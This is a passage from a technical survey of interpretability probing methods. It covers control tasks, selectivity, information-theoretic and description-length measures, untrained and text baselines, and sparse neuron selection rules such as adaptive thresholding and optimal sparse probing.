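They tested the argument by replacing a two-layer transformer's usual linear unembedding with a small nonlinear network and training the model to divide numbers modulo 97. The nonlinear network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle even without a linear output, and in those the linear probe succeeded too. The experiment shows that a model with a nonlinear output can store answers in a form that a linear probe mostly can't read. The result is less informative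 about ordinary transformers, where the final answer is linearly readable by construction because the output layer is itself a linear probe. That guarantee doesn't cover features in earlier layers, which most probing studies examine.

Lee and colleagues surveyed studies of sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness, among others, and found that they report the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best at layer 15. This also counts against the output layer as the main cause, because linear probes should then work best just before it. An earlier theory by Yibo Jiang and others has the same problem, since it shows that the standard training objective encourages linear structure only in the last layer. The attention part of the argument applies at every layer, so it avoids this objection, but the objection about carrying information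 without decoding it still applies.

A test with no trained probe gives better support. If "France" has one direction in all contexts, the activation for the word "France" should provide it. Saurez and colleagues used the activations of class names as directions to classify indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, this picked the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. These scores come from the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention layers), and choosing the best head raises them somewhat. They still suggest that some features keep the same direction across very different wordings. In the much smaller GPT2-Small, the scores were 38% for countries and 17% for emotions, and the emotion score was no better than guessing. GPT2-Small has the same kinds of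 linear map, so the architecture alone can't be enough to produce consistent directions, although a small model may not represent emotions well in the first place.

Training data may partly explain the linear structure. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which Jack Merullo and others tested whether a linear map could turn the activation for a country into the activation for its capital, and likewise for other kinds of pairs. It could when the two often appeared together in the training text, as countries and capitals do, but not for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives. This is a correlation, and it is still unknown whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear structure.

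## Controls that separate the model's contribution from the probe's

A high held-out score rules out a probe that fits its training labels and guesses on anything new, but it doesn't rule out subtler kinds of memorization. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from its activation. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, and most of them nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can identify a word from its activation could memorize the part of speech for each word ("table" is a noun, "quickly" is an adverb) and do well on new sentences, even if the model had never grouped words by part of speech.

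A probe can score well for three reasons. The network may have computed the feature in a readable form. The probe may have learned the feature from the labels and used the activations only to identify the input. Or surface cues in the data, such as certain words or the length of a text, may let any classifier predict the labels.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn such a dictionary. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, matching the tags' usual frequencies. Every occurrence of a word then had the same random tag, whatever the sentence. No network could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. Since most words recur, a probe that memorizes the tags also does well on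 held-out sentences. This is a control task, and selectivity compares it with the real one:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model made of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The probes trained on about 40,000 sentences, with these results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
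|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on real tags. But the large neural probe could also memorize a random tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo computed. The linear probe memorized less, though its 71.2% accuracy on random tags is still high. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training. It lowered the large neural probe's selectivity slightly, to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer and training on fewer sentences each worked much better.

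In a harder task, probes predicted which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The large neural probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the closest counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task. The neural probe may have scored higher because it uses information in the activations that the bilinear probe can't extract, or because it is better at learning the task itself, and selectivity alone isn't enough to tell which.

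Measuring selectivity also reversed a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the linear probe did too, with 97.2% accuracy against 96.6%. But it could memorize random tags for 71.2% of words from the first layer and only 65.2% from the second, so its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input, and that probes on the second layer must rely more on something the network computed. On grammatical dependencies, however, the bilinear probe's selectivity was slightly higher on the first layer, at 6.7 against 6.2.

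Many later controls drop the rule that each word keeps its random label, so they no longer test how much the probe can memorize. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe for ten emotions that scored 10.6% after training on shuffled labels, where guessing would give 10%. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, gave each multiple-choice question about an image a random answer and took the probe's much higher score on the real answers as ruling out probe capacity as the explanation. But when each example gets a separate random label, the probe can learn nothing that carries over to new examples, so its held-out score will be near guessing whatever its capacity. "Selectivity" is then just accuracy above chance. Such a control can still reveal errors in the procedure, which is how Braun (2026) uses it in *Excess Separability*. A score above chance on random labels usually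 means that information has leaked from the training data into the test data.

### The objection from information theory

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues against the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. Learning which words are nouns is part of learning a language, and people do much of it by memorizing. The paper also points out that the ideal solver for a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. The table returns the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new.

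Their deeper objection was to the question itself, whether a representation encodes a feature or the probe has learned it. Let $T$ be the label, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the network's representation of it. The information that $R$ carries about the label is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. Processing data can lose information about $T$ but never add any. Since the network computes $R$ from $S$, it follows that $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences have exactly the same representation, one could in principle also work back from $R$ to $S$, so $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$. The two must be equal. Every layer then contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and so does an untrained network, provided it also keeps sentences distinct.

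On this view a probe only estimates a quantity that is already fixed. Its average cross-entropy on new data, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, which gives

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The most accurate probe has the tightest bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, however complex.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns ideal probes, and an experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows how far real probes are from ideal. They compared BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word and ignores context. BERT's activations can't contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors, because they also determine the word. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimated information was lower for BERT, even though the researchers trained 50 deep neural probes for each estimate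 and kept the best. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. The researchers attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

What a real probe can extract therefore depends on the form of the information as well as its amount. Alain and Bengio made the same point by comparing a picture with its raw computer code. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and end by asking for a rigorous definition of how easy a feature is to extract. Their results also show that part of speech is a poor test of what a network does with context, because in English, fastText's vectors alone, which don't use context, removed 89% of the uncertainty.

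### Measuring how easily a probe can read a feature

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed one such definition in 2020, based on description length. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits them in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. To avoid sending the probe's weights as well, the two sides train identical probes as they go. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any probe, both sides train a probe on that block, and they use it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. With $c$ possible labels and blocks ending at examples $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_B = n$, the total is

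$$L = n_1 \log_2 c \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{B-1} \; \sum_{j=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $n_i$ examples. A short total means that the probe predicted new labels well after seeing only a few.

Here is an invented case with 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two layers:

| Labels sent | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
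| 101–200 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 280 bits | 430 bits |

By the last block, both probes typically give the correct label a probability of about 0.87, so the two layers would get the same ordinary test score. The description length is shorter for layer A because 100 examples were enough to find the feature there. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, no probe would help and the total description length would be about 1,000 bits.

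Barez and colleagues note that this changes the question from whether a probe can extract a feature to how easily it can. A probe can still memorize, but doing so raises the total, because it needs many examples to learn a separate tag for each word. An earlier experiment by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, which Hewitt and Liang discuss, fits this idea. With plenty of labels, probes predicted parts of speech almost as well from an untrained network as from trained ones, but with fewer labels they did clearly better from the trained networks. The total depends on the type of probe, the block sizes and the order of the examples, so it is more useful for comparing layers under one procedure than as an absolute measure.

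Yilun Xu and others took a different route in 2020, defining information relative to a limited class of readers $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear probes:

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{F}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that any reader in the class can reach using $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{F}}(T)$ is the lowest without it. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary information and Pimentel's theorem applies. With a smaller class, processing can increase usable information. For example, no linear probe can tell whether exactly one of two yes-or-no features is active, but a feed-forward layer can compute the answer. If each feature is active half the time, independently of the other, their values carry one bit of ordinary information about the answer but no linearly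 usable information. Once the layer computes the answer, the linearly usable information is one bit. The layer has increased what a linear probe measures without adding any ordinary information.

An estimate of usable information can disagree with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct answers to four-way multiple-choice questions from a model's activations. For one version of the model, the probe was right 66.0% of the time, but its cross-entropy was 1.89 bits, worse than the 1.83 bits from using each answer's overall frequency as its predicted probability. The estimated information was therefore zero. For another version, a probe with 64.9% accuracy had an estimate of 0.21 bits. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which are likely when a probe trains on about 150 questions, each represented by 2,048 numbers. A low estimate may therefore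 reflect a poorly fitted probe more than an unreadable feature.

### Untrained networks

To find out what training contributed, researchers can keep the probe and the data but replace the network with one that has random weights. Alain and Bengio's digit classifier showed why this matters, since probes worked well on it before any training. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, combined this baseline with a control task on GPT-2, an early text-generating transformer:

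| Network | Probe | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% |
| Trained | Neural | 94.0% | 69.6% |
| Untrained | Linear | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Untrained | Neural | 47.9% | 45.7% |

Training clearly made parts of speech easier to read, but it also made random tags easier to memorize. This is a problem for selectivity because it means the control score doesn't measure only the probe's own ability. The score also depends on how easily the probe can tell words apart, which is a property of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's ELMo results had already suggested this, since the same linear probe memorized more tags from one of the two layers they compared than from the other.

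The two controls can rank methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues also tested a method with no separate classifier, training vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. On the untrained network, this method's accuracy was 13.1%, barely better than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that the method learns little by itself. But on the trained network it memorized 74.5% of the random tags, more than either probe, so it was the least selective of the three.

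The strength of an untrained baseline depends on which parts researchers leave trained. Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers that combine them. A linear probe on that network reached 96.3% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags, almost the same as the 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Comparison with a partly trained baseline isolates what the network learned about context, whereas comparison with a full reset tests the effect of all its training. Selectivity differed more than accuracy, at 20.6 for the partly untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the similar accuracies don't show that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech.

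A probe can also do better on an untrained network than on trained ones. In *Shared Is Not Enough*, Kakati (2026) trained small image encoders on simulated particle showers, where the true value of every property is known, and measured how well a probe could recover a shower's shape. The table shows how much the probe reduced the median error, as a share of the error from always predicting the same value. I-JEPA trains an encoder to predict the representations of hidden image regions, and SimCLR trains it to represent two views of the same particles similarly.

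| Encoder | Larger probe (85,000 weights) | Smaller probe (8,000 weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47% | 11% |
| I-JEPA, wide predictor | 35% | 23% |
| SimCLR | 23% | 12% |
| I-JEPA, default predictor | 9% | 3% |

With the larger probe, the untrained encoder had a higher median score than every trained encoder in the study. A probe on the raw image, with no encoder, scored 48%, about the same as on the untrained encoder. Both probes were small attention networks, not linear, and the larger one could evidently work out the shape itself because the untrained encoder left the input mostly intact. This took much more training. The larger probe's score kept improving for 11,700 to 39,300 steps on untrained encoders, but peaked within 5,400 steps on the final trained encoders.

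The smaller probe removed the untrained encoder's lead, although its score on that encoder was still rising when the probe's training stopped. Kakati couldn't tell whether training the encoder had discarded the shape or only made it harder to read. The results show that a lower score than an untrained network's doesn't by itself mean a network has learned nothing about a feature, especially when the probe is powerful.

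### What the text alone reveals

If a feature is obvious from a text's words, a probe can succeed without telling us anything about what the network computed. The usual check is to train the same kind of classifier on the text instead of the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies this check to a probe that detects unsafe prompts. It counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in a prompt, scales down the counts of words that are common across prompts, and uses logistic regression to learn a weight for each word. The study also tried pairs of words, sequences of three to five characters, and the prompt's length alone. Character sequences did best, so the study used them as the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only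 if it beats both a text classifier and always giving the most common answer.

Comparing a probe with baselines that don't use the model's layers can change the conclusion a great deal. The emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* was right 63.6% of the time, 53 points better than with shuffled labels. But a classifier on word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's token embeddings, which come before its first layer, reached 54.5%. So the eleven layers up to the probe added about nine points.

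A probe's margin over word counts varies widely between features. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for sentiment with a probe transferred from another model and 0.83 with word counts, which can't handle phrases like "not bad". For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found much smaller gaps. In Gemma-3-12B, word counts reached 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the probes were only 0.01 to 0.03 better. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. This shows that word counts miss something, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the activations contain some structure that the text alone can't provide. The model computes its activations from the text, so by Pimentel's argument a good enough text classifier could recover the same information.

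A more convincing test uses texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, and included 220 such requests. On these, the probes beat classifiers based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the kind of capability. The probes were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for stronger text classifiers, including one that used sentence embeddings from another neural network.

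A model may represent a feature even if a probe on its activations does no better than a classifier on the text. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes identified the kind of reasoning step a model was taking, and they generally did better than a text classifier based on word counts. The text classifier did slightly better only on decomposition (splitting a problem into parts), because models use stock phrases for it. The model may well represent decomposition internally, but this dataset can't provide evidence of it.

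A weak text baseline can also make a probe look good. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* found that a word-count classifier for toxicity rose from an AUC of 0.84 with 500 labels to 0.90 with about 5,000, so a fair comparison needs enough labels for both. Braun showed the problem in simulations of a test for whether a model had seen a benchmark during training. The test subtracted the accuracy of a surface-feature classifier from that of a probe. In the simulated data the model had never seen the benchmark, so the test should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It raised one 3% of the time with 96 surface features, but 99% of the time with 1,200. The extra features made the baseline harder to fit, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. Word-count baselines often have thousands of inputs, so they may be prone to the same error when labels are scarce.

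### Position as a shortcut

An activation also reflects its token's position in the text, and some features are more common at certain positions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied single activations from the written reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. A linear probe predicted this label with an average AUC of 0.836 across 25 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. But activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by estimating position.

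One study adapted the control task in two ways. First, it gave each position in the reasoning a random label, shared by all questions. A probe can predict this label on new questions only by recognizing the position, and its AUC was 0.615. Second, it shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any link to the particular question. The AUC was then 0.552. Position therefore explains only a small part of the real probe's score. However, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B failed on one task about judging causes, with an AUC of 0.524, slightly below the score with a random label for each position.

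Scoring a probe separately within each part of the text can also control for position, without random labels. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* did this for each fifth of the reasoning, and the AUC for Qwen3-8B stayed between 0.92 and 0.97. This requires enough examples of each feature in every part, and only five to seven kinds of reasoning step had enough.

### Which control answers which doubt

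The bare claim that a feature is linearly readable needs only a linear probe and a clean held-out test. The other controls matter for the further claim that the network did something to make it readable. They address different doubts, so passing one is no substitute for another:

| Doubt | Control | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaked from the training data into the test data | A random label for each example | The probe may have memorized words or positions |
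| The probe memorized a label for each word or position | A random label for each word or position | The control score also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word or position |
| The probe needed many labels to work out the feature | Description length | The result depends on the type of probe and the order of the data |
| The feature was just as readable before training | The same probe on an untrained network | A powerful probe can do the work itself, and hide what training added |
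| The words alone reveal the label | The best available text classifier, with the same labels | A better text classifier might close the gap |
| The probe only reads how far along the text is | Labels shuffled within each position, or separate scores by position | Other cues may vary among tokens at the same position |

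## How sparse probing chooses a few neurons

Limiting a probe to $k$ neurons tests how concentrated the readable information is, which the controls above don't show. The limited probe can score well only if some set of $k$ neurons carries the information.

Limiting a probe to a few neurons also leaves it much less room to memorize its training labels. By Cover's formula, a probe with one neuron and a constant can fit only $2n$ of the $2^n$ labellings of $n$ examples. Even with a free choice among 2,048 neurons, it can fit at most about four million of the $2^{1024}$ labellings of 1,024 examples. If a one-neuron probe fits its training labels perfectly, the neuron's activation therefore almost certainly reflects a real pattern in them, though that pattern may be a shortcut, such as the presence of a particular word.

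### Why neurons suit sparse probes better than the residual stream

A sparse probe can find a feature only if the feature roughly lines up with a few coordinates. Suppose one coordinate of an activation of length 2,048 separates French from other text. Its average is 4 units higher on French, and every coordinate has independent, normally distributed noise of 1 unit. For two equally common classes whose averages differ by $\Delta$, a threshold halfway between them is right with probability

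$$\Phi(\Delta/2)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Here that is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. Now rotate the axes at random. A dense probe does exactly as well as before, because its weights can rotate too. But the 4 units now spread over all the coordinates, typically about 0.09 each, and even the best single coordinate gives an accuracy of only about 56%.

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in this way, but the nonlinearity fixes the axes of the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues probe neurons after the nonlinearity because the model's next step maps those values linearly to the residual stream. They also tested whether the neuron axes matter in practice, using four early layers of a model from the Pythia family of open language models. Single neurons detected compound words such as "social security" better than single coordinates did after the neurons'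 activations were multiplied by a random matrix. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

### Scoring neurons one at a time

The smallest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 2,048 neurons per layer. That makes about 1.4 billion possible sets of three neurons, and nearly $10^{22}$ sets of eight. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Most researchers therefore score each neuron, take the $k$ with the highest scores, and train a new probe on those.

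The simplest score is the difference of class means, the gap between a neuron's average on positive examples and its average on negative ones:

$$s_j = \big|\,\bar x_j^{+} - \bar x_j^{-}\,\big|$$

Ranking neurons by the difference in their mean activation between classes takes almost no computation, but it depends on each neuron's scale. A neuron with a gap of 2 and noise of 10 outranks one with a gap of 1 and noise of 1, even though the first gives 54% accuracy and the second gives 69%. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which ranks learned directions instead of neurons, first divides each direction's activations by their average nonzero size. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the F-statistic, which compares the variation between classes with the variation within them. Its scores were almost identical to those from the plain difference, so scale evidently mattered little in the models they studied.

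Another score is mutual information, the amount by which a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect patterns that a difference of means misses. For example, if a neuron is either very high or very low on French text and near zero otherwise, the class means may be equal while the mutual information is large. Detecting such patterns isn't always an advantage, since a linear probe on that neuron alone couldn't separate the classes. Estimating mutual information for continuous values is also slow. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a simpler version for autoencoder latents, based on whether each latent is active.

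Researchers must compute the score from training data only, whichever score they use. With 2,048 neurons of pure noise and 50 examples of each class, the highest-ranked neuron will typically show a gap of about 0.7 by chance, which looks like 64% accuracy. If researchers also use the test examples to select that neuron, part of this chance effect inflates the test score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this in cross-validation by repeating the selection within each training fold.

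### How ranking goes wrong

Scores for individual neurons ignore overlap between them. Take three neurons, each with noise of 1. Neurons A and B are exact copies, noise included, with a gap of 1.0 between the class means. Neuron C has a gap of only 0.6, but its noise is independent of theirs. Ranking by difference of means selects A and B. Since B adds nothing to A, the probe's accuracy is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69.1%. For neurons with independent noise, the gaps combine like the sides of a right triangle, so A and C together have a gap of

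$$\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 1.17$$

and an accuracy of 72.0%. If B's noise had been independent of A's, A and B would have been the best pair, with 76.0%. The scores of the three neurons are the same in both cases, so no rule based on those scores alone can get both right.

Ranking can also miss a neuron that is useless alone but useful with another. Suppose neuron D has the same average in both classes, which puts it at the bottom of a ranking by difference of means, but its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with A's. A probe can subtract some of D from A to cancel part of the noise, which raises the accuracy from 69.1% to 79.8%.

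Results on real models are consistent with this overlap. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) used neuron activations at the end of a question to predict whether a model's answer would be false. It ranked neurons from all layers by a variant of the difference of means. With thousands of neurons, the top-ranked sets did slightly worse than random ones in all three models tested (for example, an average AUC of 0.825 against 0.829 in Mistral-7B). But in comparisons with 4 to 256 neurons on a set of trivia questions, the top-ranked neurons always beat the average of random sets from the same layers, and the margin was largest for the smallest sets. Individual scores evidently identified informative neurons, but adding more top-ranked neurons repeated much of the same information.

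### Penalties that remove neurons

Training a probe on all the neurons at once takes some of this overlap into account. Replacing the usual squared penalty with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ to the loss, can make some weights exactly zero. The slope of the L1 penalty stays at $\lambda$ as a weight approaches zero, so a neuron keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the prediction loss at a rate of at least $\lambda$. A squared penalty flattens out near zero, so it makes weights small but rarely exactly zero. To get exactly $k$ neurons, researchers take those with the largest absolute weights. They then train a new probe on them, because the L1 penalty also shrinks the weights that remain.

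An L1-penalized probe led to the discovery of one of the best-known single units in a language model. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They noticed that an L1 penalty helped when labels were scarce, looked at which units had large weights, and found one that tracked sentiment. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified 92.30% of movie reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% when using all 4,096 units.

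An L1 penalty gives a less stable selection when neurons are redundant. If two neurons are exact copies, the penalty is the same however the probe divides a weight between them, so the choice between them is arbitrary. *H-Neurons* (2025) used an L1-penalized probe to find neurons associated with false answers, usually fewer than one in a thousand. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict false answers, but found that they had been picked from larger groups of correlated neurons. None was selected for all three question-answering datasets.

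A squared penalty instead spreads weight across copies, because splitting a weight $w$ evenly between two copies reduces the penalty from $w^2$ to $2(w/2)^2 = w^2/2$. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) used both penalties together, a method called the elastic net, so that the probe would find single specialized units as well as correlated groups. It ranked the units of a recurrent translation network by the size of their weights. A probe for English parts of speech reached 93.5% accuracy with all the units, 89.1% after retraining on the top tenth, and 80.6% after retraining on the bottom tenth. The ranking was clearly informative, but the lowest-ranked units also carried information about parts of speech. Giving each word its most common tag scored 91.6%, so a probe could have achieved much of its accuracy just by identifying words.

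### Adaptive thresholding

Gurnee and colleagues extended this approach by retraining the probe as the number of neurons falls. Their procedure, adaptive thresholding, has these steps:

1. Start with all the neurons in a layer, or with a large set that passes a quick filter.
2. Train a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty on the current neurons.
3. Keep a smaller number of neurons, those with the largest absolute weights.
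4. Retrain on those neurons, record the score, and return to step 3 until only one neuron is left.

The example with A, B and C shows why retraining matters. If the penalty is small, the ideal weight for an independent neuron with noise of 1 equals its gap. A probe on all three neurons therefore gives C a weight of 0.6 and splits a weight of 1.0 evenly between the copies, A and B. Cutting to two neurons keeps C and one of the copies, which is the best pair. Retraining then raises the copy's weight from 0.5 to 1.0, so the final cut correctly removes C. Without retraining, the final cut would have kept C for $k=1$, which gives only 61.8% accuracy.

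The procedure can't restore a neuron after removing it, so the removal schedule also matters. With ten copies of A, each would have a weight of about 0.1, and a single cut from eleven neurons to one would keep C and discard every copy of A. A gradual schedule is safer but requires training more probes. One pass still provides results for a wide range of $k$, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to go from 256 neurons down to one.

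### Optimal sparse probing

Optimal sparse probing can prove that no other set of $k$ neurons would have given a lower training loss. It uses an algorithm by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*. Let $s$ be a list with a 1 for each neuron the probe may use and a 0 for every other neuron. Let $c(s)$ be the lowest loss that a probe on those neurons can reach, including a squared penalty of $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\gamma$. Bertsimas and colleagues show that

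$$c(s) = \max_{\alpha}\Big[D(\alpha) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j s_j\,(X_j\cdot\alpha)^2\Big]$$

Here $X_j$ is the vector of neuron $j$'s activations on the training examples; $\alpha$ has one entry per example, and its entries sum to zero; and $D(\alpha)$ doesn't depend on which neurons are chosen.

Suppose a probe trained on one set $t$ gives the maximizing values $\alpha_t$. Putting $\alpha_t$ into the formula for any other set $s$ gives either the true maximum or something lower. Therefore

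$$c(s) \ge c(t) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j (s_j - t_j)\,(X_j\cdot\alpha_t)^2$$

Training one probe thus puts a lower bound, or cut, on the loss of every other set of neurons. With the loss Gurnee and colleagues used, $\alpha_t$ is nonzero only for examples that the probe gets wrong or classifies by a narrow margin. The bound drops most for neurons whose values match the pattern of those errors, since adding them could reduce the loss most. If the bound for a set is higher than a loss already reached, that set can't be the best, so there is no need to train a probe on it.

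The cutting-plane algorithm repeats this:

1. Start with a set of $k$ neurons, for instance from an L1-penalized probe.
2. Train a probe on the set, record its loss, and add the resulting cut to a list.
3. Use an integer-programming solver to find the set whose loss could be lowest according to all the cuts so far. That value is a lower bound for every set.
4. Stop if the bound has reached the lowest recorded loss. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new set.

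The algorithm must end, because the number of sets is finite and the solver can return to an old set only if the bound has reached that set's recorded loss, at which point it stops. In simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues with 1,000 inputs, of which 30 mattered, the algorithm hit a three-minute limit with few examples but finished in seconds with many. It often found the best set quickly and spent most of its time proving that nothing was better. A weaker penalty also made it slower.

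To keep the problem manageable, Gurnee and colleagues gave the algorithm only the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means and stopped it after 60 seconds, which was often too short for larger $k$. When the algorithm finishes, it proves only that its set is the best among those 50 neurons, for one loss function and one penalty. A neuron like D would not have passed the filter. Faster solvers could relax these limits. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) uses graphics processors to compute such bounds orders of magnitude faster.

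### When each rule is practical

Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these rules on over 100 features in seven Pythia models. The table gives the average F1 score on test data, using the best layer for each feature and model. All the rules except optimal sparse probing started from the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means.

| Rule | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=8$ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
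| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1-penalized probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |

As the worked example would predict, scoring neurons one at a time works well for $k=1$, when overlap can't matter, and falls slightly behind as $k$ grows, while the L1-penalized probe does the reverse because its weights measure what a neuron adds to all the others. But the gaps are small, and the difference of means is by far the fastest method, so Gurnee and colleagues recommend it for very large searches. They suggest adaptive thresholding for sweeping over many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing for small $k$ when a guarantee is worth the time.

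Recent work often uses the fast rule of ranking neurons by difference of means. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies it to the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, then trains an L1-penalized logistic regression on the top $k$ neurons.

### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers used to test a ranking of neurons by taking the top $k$ and training the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that the resulting accuracy depends on both the ranking and the probe, so it can't measure the quality of either one alone. High accuracy can come from a strong probe trained on badly chosen neurons or an ordinary probe trained on well-chosen ones.

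To separate the two, they combined rankings and probes from different methods. One ranking came from the weights of a linear probe. Another came from a Gaussian probe, which models the activations of each class as a normal distribution and adds whichever neuron improves its predictions most. A third used the difference of class means. They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst neurons came first, and added a random one. They tested the combinations on grammatical features such as tense and gender in nine languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. (The "neurons" here were coordinates of BERT's layer outputs, which are closer to the residual stream than to feed-forward neurons.)

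In about half of the 156 cases, one probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the other probe with its own supposedly best ranking. The better probe was often the Gaussian one, which was also less selective and so probably relied more on memorizing words. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. This may be because the linear weights ranked redundant neurons together, while the Gaussian method chooses each neuron for what it adds to those already chosen.

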